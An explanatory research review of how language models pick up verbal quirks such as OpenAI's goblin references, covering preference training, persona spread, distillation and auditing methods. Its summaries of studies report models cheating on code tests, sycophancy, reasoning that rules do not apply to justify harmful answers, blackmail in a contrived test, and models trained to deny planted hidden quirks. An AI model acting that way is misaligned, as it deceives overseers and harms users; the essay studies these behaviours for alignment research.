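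*Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) extends the work on "delve" from a single word to a whole construction. It studies the figure of speech in which a speaker corrects a statement to something stronger, as in "he is good, indeed excellent". Boggia counts "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation" as the same figure, and attributes chatbots' use of it to promotional writing in the training text and, above all, to human raters who like confident answers. Boggia acknowledges that this attribution "is inferential". The essay's measurements compare people with three finished Claude models but include no base model, so they can't show what preference training changed.

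Those measurements are also hard to explain by a general preference for confidence. In speeches, the models used the rhetorical figure 33.5 times per 10,000 words, compared with 14.9 for human speakers, but in informal answers to questions they used it much less than people did (1.3 compared with 8.2). Neither difference would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of genres tested. If both are real, the reward for the figure must depend heavily on the genre.

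Peng and colleagues have better evidence about training, because they could examine open models at successive stages. In two public sets of preference data, the chosen answers were 14.7 and 26.5 per cent more likely than the rejected ones to contain the Mandarin "not X but Y". Both models trained directly on preferences used the pattern more afterwards. The researchers stress that they only observed these increases and did not retrain a model with the pattern removed from its data. Ten of the twelve open-model versions used the pattern fewer than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.94 in human writing and 2.4 to 8.7 in commercial models. The open training data therefore hasn't reproduced the commercial models' heavy use of it.

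An experiment on story writing comes closer to showing cause and effect. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), reinforcement learning with a judge's scores raised a small model's phrase-repetition score from 11.51 to 13.58. The paper attributes this to judges tending to overlook repeated wording. A different method, with pairwise comparisons and a staged curriculum, lowered the score to 7.52, so reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably make prose more repetitive.

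### Other explanations

Word frequency in pretraining text is a poor explanation for why models overuse "delve". Juzek and Ward found that the overused words were far rarer in scientific abstracts, news and Wikipedia than in ChatGPT's abstracts. They also checked the popular theory that "delve" came from the English of African raters, and found no variety of English in which the words were especially common. But their collection had only about a million words for most varieties, which is a small sample for measuring rare words.

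Pretraining can still influence which words become favourites. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models to name one item in each of 95 categories, such as a tree or a tool, and to "pick a word". The models answered the last request with "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time, even though it was one of the rarer words offered. The favourite answer was the most common word on offer in only 14 of the 96 cases, so word frequency alone doesn't explain the preferences. Yet the several base models Parikh checked already ranked the eventual favourite first among the leading answers in 56 to 68 per cent of cases, which suggests that something like the later preference existed before anyone had rewarded it.

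Imitation during supervised fine-tuning is a stronger rival explanation. Parikh prompted successive versions of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, with "pick a word" about 200 times each. The base model never answered "serendipity", but after supervised fine-tuning the model did so 14 per cent of the time. The share fell to 7 per cent after preference training and 2 per cent after reinforcement learning, so in this case the stages with a reward weakened the habit. The word appears in only 395 of 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, and in some of these it is the output of a made-up tool for generating random words. Two smaller open models never produced it, so the habit may be peculiar to one training run.

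This is a problem for the second "delve" study, in which Juzek and Ward attribute the gap between Base and Instruct to human feedback partly because, they say, instruction tuning isn't known to cause overused words. Parikh has since shown that supervised fine-tuning can introduce a favourite word, and Peng and colleagues found more of the Mandarin pattern after supervised fine-tuning in all five of their model families. Comparing only the first and last versions of a model can't separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of human feedback. Wu and colleagues judge that the mechanism in the original "delve" study also "remains unsettled".

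The prompt can also account for part of a quirk. Juzek and Ward suggest that a request for scientific prose may itself elicit "delve" and "intricate", and OpenAI accepts that the Nerdy prompt explained some of the goblins. In the odds formula, the prompt changes the starting odds and the reward multiplies them. Suppose that a playful prompt raises the share of answers mentioning goblins from 0.1 to 1 per cent, and that the reward multiplies the odds by 20. The reward alone would give about 2 per cent, but the prompt and reward together give about 17 per cent. Most of that total requires both, so there is no single correct way to divide it between them.

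## How a quirk spreads to other personas and later models

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of goblins also became more common in answers without that prompt. Every persona uses the same weights, so when training makes "goblin" more likely after the Nerdy prompt, it changes weights that the model also uses to answer a tax question with no system prompt.

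The adjustment can still affect one persona far more than another. As a simplification, suppose that the log-odds of a goblin mention (the natural logarithm of the odds) has two parts:

log-odds of "goblin" = shared part + part specific to the prompt

Suppose 2 per cent of Nerdy answers and 0.1 per cent of default answers mention goblins. If training adds 1 to the part of the log-odds specific to Nerdy, the odds under that prompt grow by a factor of about 2.7, so the Nerdy share rises to 5.3 per cent and the default share doesn't change. If training adds 1 to the shared part instead, the odds grow by the same factor under every prompt, so the Nerdy share rises just as much, but the default share also rises, to 0.27 per cent.

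A change in the shared part therefore raises a rare word's frequency by nearly the same proportion under every persona, as OpenAI observed during training. In the released models, the word's frequency rose much less under the default persona than under Nerdy, which implies that only about 13 per cent of Nerdy's increase in log-odds between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 was shared. Real networks are not neatly divided into shared and persona-specific parts, but some habits spread much further than others, and researchers have started to investigate why.

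### Why some habits stay with their prompt

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, propose that a model's default persona influences its behaviour under every prompt, while particular prompts add local personas on top. If a training prompt brings out a persona close to the default, training will tend to change the default persona, and the new behaviour will spread to other personas. If the prompt brings out a very different persona, the behaviour will tend to stay with that persona.

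The researchers tested this with the word "goblin". They had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answer 10,000 user requests from a public training set. Its prompt combined the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt with an instruction to always include a goblin. When asked for the time in Perth, the model mentioned "the ancient wisdom of the goblins". The researchers kept only answers that contained the word.

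They then trained models on these answers with supervised fine-tuning, varying the system prompt between training runs. The prompts included "You are a helpful assistant", the Nerdy line, and descriptions of an angel, a merchant and a competitive person. The requests and answers stayed the same, so differences in how far the goblins spread should come from the prompt. The researchers did the same for three other behaviours: short reasoning in maths, sycophancy about a user's arithmetic, and code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. They trained 120 models in total, one for each combination of 15 training prompts, four behaviours and two base models (Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B).

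For each one they calculated how closely the behaviour stuck to its training prompt:

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under the other prompts

When Qwen3-4B learned the goblin habit under "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 56.0 per cent of answers under that prompt and 39.4 per cent under other prompts, excluding those that openly request the behaviour. The difference between the two rates, called narrowness, was 16.6 points. In a test that used the same goblin-filled answers with three different training prompts, the habit barely spread to other prompts, with goblins appearing in an average of 63.8 per cent of answers under the training prompts and 0.4 per cent under the others.

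To measure how close a prompt is to the default persona, Zhao and colleagues ran the models on 10,000 web texts before any fine-tuning. For each prompt, they averaged the model's activations, the numbers that a network computes while it processes text, at the last token of the input. This gave a long list of numbers, or vector, for each prompt, which they compared with the vector for the model's default prompt:

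distance = 1 − cosine of the angle between the two vectors

The distance is zero if the vectors point in the same direction. The researchers averaged it over the network's middle layers.

More distant prompts tended to produce narrower habits. The correlation between distance and narrowness, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B, so distance accounts for roughly half of the variation in narrowness in the first model and a third in the second. The correlations fell to 0.60 and 0.47 when the researchers compared only the prompts' rank order, so a few extreme prompts may be responsible for some of the fit. Zhao and colleagues use distance only to predict which prompts will produce narrower habits than others, and it can't predict how far a particular habit will spread.

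They also tested which part of the input each habit depends on. While a fine-tuned model processed a request, they replaced its activations in one layer with those of the same model before fine-tuning. They did this either at the system prompt or at the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn, which are the same in every conversation. In models with a narrow goblin habit, replacing the activations at the system prompt removed much of the habit, while replacing them at the marker tokens did little. The model trained as a helpful assistant showed the reverse, which is consistent with a shared component that operates regardless of the system prompt.

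Other work also suggests that narrow training changes something that a model's personas share. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares models before and after training on a narrow subject. Their activations differed consistently even on the first few tokens of random text, and adding that difference to a model's activations made it write text resembling the training material. The difference may be too small to change ordinary answers, though, so training can affect activations in every context while the resulting habit appears in only one persona.

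### What earlier training changes

When Zhao and colleagues trained the goblin habit under the Nerdy line itself, narrowness was 61.9 points, meaning that most of the habit stayed with the persona. This was surprising, because OpenAI saw the habit spread beyond the persona with a longer version of the same prompt.

Two-stage training experiments offer a possible explanation. The first stage trained models to mention goblins under the default prompt, and the second continued training the same behaviour under another prompt. The rates below are averages over three choices of the second prompt.

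| Training | Goblins under the later prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Later prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Default prompt, then later prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training under the later prompt alone hardly changed how often goblins appeared under the other prompts. When it followed training under the default prompt, it raised the rate under the other prompts by 21.6 points, about two-thirds of the 32.6-point rise under the later prompt itself. Goblins were already common under all the prompts by then, which would have lowered narrowness in any case, but that doesn't explain why more training under one prompt made them still more common under the others.

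OpenAI's models may have been in a similar position. If ChatGPT already had a mild goblin habit in its default persona, rewarding that habit in the Nerdy persona could have strengthened it in every persona. The early rise after the launch of GPT-5.1 would fit this explanation, but outsiders can't check it because OpenAI hasn't published the order of its training stages.

Earlier training can affect how narrowly a model learns a later behavior, even when the two are unrelated. Models that had first learned to mention goblins under the default prompt later learned sycophancy less narrowly, with the measure of narrowness falling from 20.7 points to 7.4. The goblin training had also moved the later prompts' vectors closer to the default persona's, as the theory predicts.

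Zhao and colleagues then deliberately reduced the distance. Before teaching a model any of the behaviours, they trained it to respond to 8,000 web texts under the Nerdy line as it would under the default prompt. This cut the distance from 0.0221 to 0.0014. Narrowness fell from 26.0 points to 5.6 for sycophancy and from 18.5 to −0.1 for cheating on code, but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins. The change was in the predicted direction in every test, across three prompts and three behaviours. However, the goblin habit stayed mostly confined to the persona even when the distance was almost gone, so distance can't be the only factor.

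The study also differs from OpenAI's case in its models, data and training method. Its models are small, with 4 and 8 billion weights, and every goblin training answer contained the word, whereas only some of OpenAI's rewarded answers did. The correlations come from supervised fine-tuning, while OpenAI applied its reward during reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues ran one reinforcement learning experiment, in which Qwen3-4B learned to cheat on coding problems under a prompt that described it as an expert programmer. It cheated in 49.8 per cent of answers under that prompt, 41.8 per cent with no system prompt and 54.7 per cent as a "helpful assistant". A reward given under one prompt can therefore produce behaviour that spreads beyond that prompt. But because the experiment used only one training prompt, it can't show whether distance also predicts the spread in reinforcement learning.

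### Characters, incentives and traits that don't spread

*Story Imprinting* (2026) varies the character in the training text instead of the system prompt. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and the open model Kimi-K2.6 on short stories about people. When somebody told a character not to do something, polite and helpful characters abruptly started talking about bees, while dismissive characters talked about crows. After training, the chatbots took up the helpful characters' quirk more often than the dismissive characters' quirk in ordinary conversations.

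A quirk can move from fiction into chat, and it moves more readily between characters that resemble each other, which the researchers call the affinity effect. The effect also appeared outside the default persona. When a system prompt made the model unhelpful and dismissive, it picked up more from the dismissive characters. ChatGPT's Nerdy mentor was supposed to be wise and useful, much like the default assistant, which would favour transfer. Zhao and colleagues' results for the Nerdy line suggest the opposite, and nobody outside OpenAI has been able to measure either kind of resemblance in its models.

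A behaviour may also spread less if the training prompt already asks for it. Zhao and colleagues cite several studies in which describing a trait in the prompt during training made the trait less common under other prompts. A likely reason is that the prompt already makes the trait probable, so the examples are less surprising and training changes the weights less. By this reasoning, the Nerdy prompt would have produced much of the playfulness it requested, but the model would have had to learn the goblin references, which the prompt did not request, through changes to its weights.

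Often, though, developers want a trait to spread and it doesn't. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The apparent contradiction with the goblin case involves two very different traits. Honesty requires different conduct in a medical conversation than in a coding task, so a model has to learn what it means in each. The phrase "little goblin" needs no such adaptation. Cases that spread are also more likely to become known. If the goblins had stayed inside a preset as little used as Nerdy, far fewer people would have noticed them, and OpenAI might never have written about them.

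An experiment on a much more serious behaviour also found little spread. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, used reinforcement learning to make gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, answer harmful requests if they were disguised as maths problems. After 60 training steps, its rate of seriously harmful answers to disguised requests had risen from 8 to 82 per cent. The rate rose somewhat for requests disguised as code but barely for plain ones. But the researchers had penalised harmful answers whenever the disguise was absent, so the training itself discouraged spread. OpenAI describes no corresponding penalty for mentioning goblins outside the Nerdy persona.

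A more general theory comes from Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which van der Weij wrote with colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It offers a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

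Creature metaphors were probably one of those strategies for a model trained with the Nerdy reward, since they fit almost any answer. If so, training the Nerdy persona on a wider range of requests could have strengthened the model's preference for goblin metaphors over better jokes. This extends the framework to a case it wasn't built around, and OpenAI hasn't published the data needed to test this explanation.

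### Effects beyond wording

Training a model to adopt a persona can affect its accuracy as well as its vocabulary. Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that training models to be warmer raised their error rates by 10 to 30 percentage points. Monitoring such a model only for pet phrases would miss the increase in errors, which is the more important change.

The story experiments show how indirect these effects can be. In one experiment, most of the 6,000 training stories showed a person giving good advice, but in 100 of the stories someone insulted the adviser, who then began to give subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. After training on these stories, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of test conversations where the user became rude and in none where the user stayed polite. A version trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9 per cent of the rude conversations.

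In another experiment, the characters never voiced their preferences, and the narration only hinted at them. For instance, a woman's fingers paused mid-keystroke at the mention of a spreadsheet function, though she still gave correct advice about spreadsheets willingly. After training on such stories, Kimi-K2.6 was less likely to choose a spreadsheet task over comforting someone. The trait had spread from descriptions of body language to the model's own decisions, without a shared phrase that a word count could have found.

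Khursheed and colleagues found that a trained character changed how a model justified its harmful answers much more than it changed the answers themselves. Before running the experiment with disguised requests, they trained some copies of gpt-oss-20b to follow a set of rules, including one against helping anyone cause serious harm. These copies learned more slowly than the original to give harmful answers, but by the end of 120 steps they gave them about as often. In 92 per cent of cases, the reasoning before their answers included an argument that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34 per cent for the original model. One copy's reasoning described a shiv, an improvised knife, as "just a small weapon".

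### From one model to the next

A new model need not start afresh. OpenAI describes a loop through which it could have inherited the goblins:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive verbal quirk.
3. The quirk becomes more common in the model's rollouts.
4. Developers use some of these rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model that learns from them produces the quirk more readily.

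OpenAI adds that the same thing can happen through preference data. If both answers in a comparison come from a model that often mentions goblins, even the better one may well contain a goblin, and choosing it trains the next model to mention goblins too.

Developers routinely train models on the models' own output. In a lecture, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (2026), Lambert describes training after pretraining as many rounds in which a model generates new answers, a reward model or another language model scores them, and developers train on the results. DeepSeek did this with R1, its January 2025 reasoning model. After a stage of reinforcement learning, the model generated new answers, and DeepSeek used the best ones for another stage of supervised fine-tuning, followed by more reinforcement learning.

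This kind of selection can amplify a quirk even before the weights change. If the judge rates answers that mention goblins more highly, the answers it keeps will contain more goblins than those it discards.

Some developers now train several specialist models, called teachers, and then train a single final model, the student, to match their output. This process is called distillation. Lambert lists recent GPT models among those made this way. A habit that arose in one specialist could reach the final model through distillation, although OpenAI doesn't say the goblin habit spread this way.

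Whether the reused answers keep their original system prompts makes a large difference. Khursheed and colleagues deliberately removed theirs. They put their rules in the developer message, collected the answers, then trained the model on the same questions and answers without the message. The model learned to follow the rules without having them in its prompt. If OpenAI had reused Nerdy answers without the Nerdy prompt, it would likewise have taught the Nerdy manner to the default persona. With the prompt still attached, the manner might have spread less. OpenAI doesn't say in its post whether it kept the prompt.

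#### An invented example over three generations

Suppose 0.1 per cent of a model's answers mention goblins, and reinforcement learning then multiplies the odds of a mention by ten. Developers train the next model on a mixture of text. Half is rollouts from the finished model, and half is other text in which the rate is still 0.1 per cent. The next model copies the mixture's rate exactly, then goes through the same reinforcement learning.

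The finished first model mentions goblins in 0.99 per cent of its answers. The mixture for the next model has a rate of (0.99 + 0.1) / 2, or about 0.55 per cent, and reinforcement learning raises that to 5.2 per cent. Repeating both steps for a third model gives 21.4 per cent.

| What the developers do | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse rollouts without filtering | 1.0% | 5.2% | 21.4% |
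| Remove nine in ten goblin rollouts before reuse | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Remove all goblin rollouts before reuse | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Drop the reward after generation 1, without filtering | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

While the word is rare, each generation multiplies its share by roughly the reward's multiplier on the word's odds times the fraction of text reused from the previous model, here 10 × 0.5 = 5. The share grows as long as this product is above one. If the reward only doubled the odds and a quarter of the text came from the previous model, the product would be 0.5, and the share would settle at about 0.3 per cent.

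Removing nine in ten goblin rollouts exactly cancels the tenfold effect of the reward, so the rate stays at 1 per cent. Even a perfect filter doesn't eliminate the word, because the other text still contains it and the reward still encourages it. Without the reward, the word becomes less frequent as new text dilutes it, but its rate is still above the starting level a generation or two later.

#### Traits that get past a filter

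Experiments with other traits suggest that a model may learn something about goblins even from answers that don't mention them. The example leaves out this possibility.

Supervised fine-tuning can pass on much of a model's behaviour. For Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, researchers applied Gemini's usual supervised fine-tuning, but none of the later training stages, to pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. On a range of safety tests, these models behaved much like the public versions. Google DeepMind warns against assuming the same of other companies' models, and the tests didn't cover wording. If style carries over in the same way, though, a quirk in the fine-tuning examples could pass directly into the finished model.

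Engels and Nanda (2026), two members of the same team, then studied what happens when developers filter those examples. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* identifies three "hereditary traits" that Gemini has after supervised fine-tuning and other models don't: expressions of negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. The date confusion and the blackmail came largely from the teacher model that wrote the example answers.

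For those two traits, the researchers found small sets of requests where having another model write the answers removed the trait, but deleting the requests and their answers did not. The remaining examples evidently still contained enough of the trait to pass it on, while answers from a different teacher counteracted it. Negative emotion depended less on the teacher. *Open distillation of hereditary traits* describes how people outside the large companies can study the same kind of transfer, using as the teacher Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with a high rate of negative emotion.

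Engels and Nanda discuss seven possible reasons why filters fail. The simplest is that some examples contain the trait in such a mild form that the filter misses them. A filter that searches for "goblin" would keep an answer about a mischievous little printer, and a model might learn from it to compare faulty equipment to creatures. The examples may also suggest a certain type of assistant, leading the model to pick up other traits that go with that type.

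A quirk may also spread through subliminal learning, the name Cloud and colleagues gave in 2025 to a student model acquiring a teacher model's trait from text unrelated to that trait. According to Anthropic's account of the work, language models used as classifiers couldn't reliably detect the trait in the training text, and researchers who read many examples by hand found no sign of it. Text from a version of GPT-4.1 nano could pass a trait to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, but not to Qwen2.5, which has a different base model. The text therefore seems to contain statistical patterns that affect only closely related models.

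Later work has extended this to more complex quirks. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, began with 14 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Other researchers had given each one a hidden quirk, such as flattery, and trained it to deny having one. Prasanna and colleagues trained fresh copies of Llama 3.3 70B on these models' answers to ordinary chat requests. Under the most direct questioning, the original models admitted to their quirks in about 22 per cent of answers, compared with 65 per cent for the new copies at the point in training when their rate was highest.

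The researchers then removed every training answer in which a grader could see the quirk and trained the student models again. This removed almost none of the answers for some quirks, but more than 80 per cent for flattery. The rate at which the models admitted to a quirk didn't change significantly.

One of the 14 quirks is a stylistic one in which the model becomes drastically peppier as a conversation goes on. The training text consisted of single answers, so it couldn't show pep increasing over a conversation. The students still described the quirk in more than 80 per cent of answers to direct questions, compared with 22.5 per cent for their teacher.

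These percentages measure what the students wrote about themselves, and a model that describes a peppy habit may not have one. A separate experiment comes closer to measuring a preference. Teachers with a hidden liking for owls, wolves or elephants wrote solutions to maths problems, and students trained on those solutions became more likely to name their teacher's animal as their favourite. The students in the main experiment also shared a base model with their teachers. When Prasanna and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B as the student instead, admissions rose much less, though that model is also far smaller.

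So far, the goblins can be explained without subliminal learning. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many visible examples, and OLMo's "serendipity" suggests that even a few can be enough. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison with a version of GPT-5.5 trained without those examples, which would show how much of the habit they caused. The filtering experiments matter more for later models. Deleting every sentence with a goblin in it could still leave the next model with a tendency to use creature metaphors, particularly if it shares a base model with its teacher.

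Inherited traits don't always last. Khursheed and colleagues review several studies of whether trained character survives later training. Some traits persisted through further reinforcement learning, while others disappeared after ordinary capabilities training or training on a small amount of conflicting data. In their own experiment, they trained models to prefer American companies to foreign ones. Later training that rewarded harmful answers or cheating on code often weakened that preference, although neither reward was related to a company's nationality.

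## How developers trace a quirk to its source

Several things could make a chatbot keep mentioning goblins, including its system prompt, a reward used in training, reused training examples and a habit inherited from an earlier model. It makes sense for developers to start with quick checks, such as counting a word or removing a prompt, because retraining a large model without one of its rewards could take months.

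### Measuring the habit

Wu and colleagues propose two measures. Incidence is the share of responses that contain the pattern at least once:

incidence = responses with the pattern / all responses

Unwarranted incidence leaves out the responses in which every use was reasonable:

unwarranted incidence = responses with at least one out-of-place use / all responses

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 answers to questions about home computers, and 40 of them contain "goblin". A judge accepts ten of the 40 because the user had asked about a game with goblins in it. Incidence is 4 per cent and unwarranted incidence is 3 per cent. Suppose also that people answering similar questions on a support forum used the word in 12 of 1,000 answers, and the judge objected to two. The model's incidence is about three times the human rate, but its unwarranted incidence is 15 times the human rate.

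A baseline taken from encyclopedia articles about computers, which contain hardly any jokes, would make even an ordinary forum joke look like a quirk.

The measured rate of unwarranted use also depends on who judges it. Wu and colleagues recommend showing judges examples of appropriate use as well as errors, and reporting how often the judges disagree. A language model can judge faster but may be biased towards the pattern it is judging, as happened in the study of the Mandarin "not X but Y".

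Longer answers give any pattern more chances to appear. If each 100 words has an independent 1 per cent chance of containing the word "goblin", it will appear in 2 per cent of 200-word answers and 7.7 per cent of 800-word answers. A model that has merely become wordier can therefore seem to have acquired a quirk. Counting occurrences per thousand words corrects for length, but a few answers that repeat the word many times can inflate that rate, so it helps to also report the share of answers that contain the word.

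Developers should also count quirks in a model's visible reasoning separately from those in its final answers. Wu and colleagues mention a forum thread about stock openings in the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, but those openings are weak evidence of how R1's answers begin.

A measurement applies to one version of a model, and the model's name may not identify the version. The Chinese company Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 22 September 2026. The model had a tendency to repeat itself when using software tools, making the same call with the same arguments more than once in a response. At 6 a.m. Chinese time on 25 September, Xiaomi replaced it with a version that repeated itself less, without changing the name that programs use to request it. Anyone who ran the same test on the 24th and the 26th would have compared two models while believing they had tested one model twice. (Xiaomi measured repeated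 tool calls, not repeated phrases, so its figures don't show whether the model's prose changed as well.)

An earlier update to another Xiaomi model, mimo-v2-flash, also left the name unchanged, according to the company's changelog. The update, in early 2026, reduced the average number of tokens the model generated on four maths, science and coding tests by 14 to 30 per cent. Those counts probably include reasoning, but if the answers also became shorter, any phrase could have appeared less often for that reason alone. Retired models can cause the same confusion because, according to a Xiaomi notice, requests for an old model automatically go to its replacement after a set date, until the old name expires.

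Wu and colleagues advise testers to record the exact model identifier, the date and time, the system prompt and the generation settings. Some developers offer dated snapshots, which are safer to test than a name that always points to the latest version. In a consumer app, the company may not reveal which model is running, so testers can record only the app and the date.

### Prompt or weights

The quickest way to look for a cause is to remove the system prompt, send the same requests to the same model and count the quirk again. If it is just as common as before, the prompt isn't needed to produce it.

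The chatbot Grok once developed a habit because of a change to its system prompt. On 14 May 2025, people who tagged Grok in posts on the social network X received replies about claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something unrelated, such as a baseball player's salary. Grok's developer, xAI, said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the reply bot's system prompt early that morning, telling it to give a particular response on a political topic. The remarks stopped within a day or so, without retraining. xAI then began publishing Grok's system prompts.

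Even before xAI explained the remarks, there were signs that the prompt had caused them. They began suddenly, on a day when the company had not announced a new model, and users noticed them in one product. The goblin references, by contrast, increased over several releases, appeared in products with different system prompts, and continued after the Nerdy preset ended.

Removing the prompt gives a less clear answer when the prompt and the weights both contribute to the quirk. In the earlier invented example, goblins appeared in 17 per cent of answers when both causes were present. Removing the prompt would cut that to 2 per cent, which would make the prompt look almost entirely responsible. A developer can see that the high rate requires both causes by also testing the model as it was before training with the reward, with and without the prompt.

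The system prompt may also be suppressing a quirk instead of causing it. Codex's base instructions forbid mentioning goblins, so removing those instructions could make goblins more common. Other text, such as custom instructions and earlier messages, can also have an effect, so a proper test has to remove it too. Outsiders can't remove ChatGPT's system prompt. They can send requests through the API without a system prompt of their own, but the app and the API may not run the same version of a model.

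### Finding the stage and the reward

If the quirk persists without a system prompt, developers next look for when the model acquired it. They save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. They can send the same requests to the checkpoints from before and after each stage and look for a jump in how often the quirk appears. Parikh used this method to find that OLMo's frequent use of "serendipity" began with supervised fine-tuning and declined during the later stages.

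Measuring how often a model uses a rare word takes many answers. If goblins appear in one answer in a thousand, there is a 37 per cent chance that a sample of 1,000 contains none (0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times). To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a developer needs about 23,500 answers from each checkpoint. Ten answers from the same conversation provide less evidence than ten from separate conversations, because a model that has already mentioned a goblin may be more likely to mention another.

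The comparison with the base model is the least reliable, because a base model may not answer a question at all. Juzek and Ward avoided this problem by having both of their models continue half-finished abstracts. Finding the stage where a quirk becomes obvious doesn't identify its cause, since a single stage can combine many datasets and several rewards. That stage may also have amplified a habit that an earlier stage introduced at a level too low to detect.

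If the jump occurred during reinforcement learning, the developer can score matched answers with each reward signal. A stricter test than OpenAI's comparison changes only the phrase. The developer takes an answer that blames "a little caching goblin", replaces this with "a small caching fault", and scores both versions:

uplift = average of (score with the goblin − score without it)

Scoring a third version, with "a little caching hiccup", would help to interpret the result. If the hiccup version scores as well as the goblin version and both score higher than the fault version, the reward is higher for playful images in general. The model's preference for goblins must then come from elsewhere, such as its starting probabilities.

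Each signal's uplift counts in proportion to its weight in the total score. Suppose mentioning a goblin adds 0.30 to a style score that makes up 20 per cent of the total, and subtracts 0.02 from a helpfulness score that makes up 80 per cent. The net uplift is 0.2 × 0.30 − 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.044, so training still favours mentioning the goblin. If style made up only 5 per cent and helpfulness 95 per cent, the net uplift would be −0.004 and training would slightly discourage it.

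Even a clear uplift shows only that the reward could have encouraged the word. Developers can test directly whether it did by retraining from the same checkpoint without the suspect signal. A short run on a small model costs much less than a full one, but habits may not spread between personas in a small model as they do in a large one.

Developers can also search the training data for the word and check where the matches came from. Many matches in text written by an earlier model would suggest that the model inherited the quirk, especially if the word is rare in text written by people. But the number of matches is a poor guide to their influence, as OLMo's "serendipity" showed. Given the experiments with filters, even a search with no matches can't rule out the data as the source.

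### Quirks that nobody has thought to count

All these checks require a developer to know which word or phrase to look for. Software can instead compare every word in two models' output, but if a developer tests 50,000 words at the 5 per cent level, about 2,500 will appear to have changed by chance. Wu and colleagues recommend using one sample to find candidates and another to test them. Developers can also use ready-made lists, but these can't include a quirk that nobody has noticed yet. One example is the Slop Score from EQ-Bench, a project that tests language models. EQ-Bench publishes the score's weights for overused words, contrast constructions and three-word sequences, which makes the score easy to check.

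#### Reading the preference data

Developers can also check which traits the training data reward before a model learns them. Preference data usually record which answer someone chose but not why. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) was an early attempt to supply the reasons. It turns a set of preferences into written principles and uses language models to evaluate those principles.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, start from the differences between the two answers in each pair. Their method has three steps:

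1. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and style, then subtracts one list from the other. A small network called a sparse autoencoder learns 32 features that describe these differences, using about four of them for any one pair.
2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard descriptions that don't match the feature well enough.
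3. A statistical model estimates how each feature relates to people's choices, after allowing for length.

The third step uses this formula:

P(A over B) = σ(α + β × feature + γ × difference in length)

Here σ(t) is 1 / (1 + e^−t), the same curve as in the earlier preference formula. α is a constant, β measures the effect of the feature, and γ measures the effect of length. A positive β means that, between two answers of the same length, people tended to choose the one with more of the feature.

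The researchers applied the method to seven public datasets and found that preferences differed widely between them. Arena's users favoured headings, lists and bold type, which raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points. Refusing a request lowered it by 31 points. Reddit users preferred informality and jokes, while raters for two of the other datasets disliked both. A reward model trained on Reddit votes might therefore encourage jokes that one trained on those two datasets would discourage.

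On average, the features achieved 67 per cent of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing. In one dataset, some people had explained their choices in writing. Of those explanations, 60.4 per cent matched at least one of the pair's four active features, while 33.3 per cent matched at least one of four inactive features picked at random.

The features are only correlated with what people prefer, so an apparent taste for emojis might really be a taste for the cheerful writing around them. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can still learn a feature that merely accompanies what people like. Spurious correlations are therefore still worth finding for developers worried about quirks.

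The method would probably have missed the goblins, though. It uses only 32 features per dataset, so each one has to describe a fairly common difference, and the published examples occur in 4 to 45 per cent of the data. A word found in one answer in a thousand would more likely be absorbed into a broader feature like "uses playful metaphors". If both answers in every pair mention goblins, the data contain no preference about goblins for the method to detect, but training on those answers would still teach the next model to use the word. A developer could make detection more likely by applying the method to answers scored by a particular reward, such as the Nerdy one, instead of to human choices.

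#### Sending in an auditor

Developers can also have one language model question another and report anything odd. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measures how well this works using 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, self-promotion or a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Prasanna and colleagues used some of these models in the distillation experiments described earlier.

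The researchers made four models for each behaviour. They planted it either with example conversations or with documents describing a fictional model that behaves that way, and then used one of two methods to train the model not to admit it.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model that could write system prompts and talk to the model under investigation. After generating 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The auditor ran 16 times on each model, 896 times in all, and succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs.

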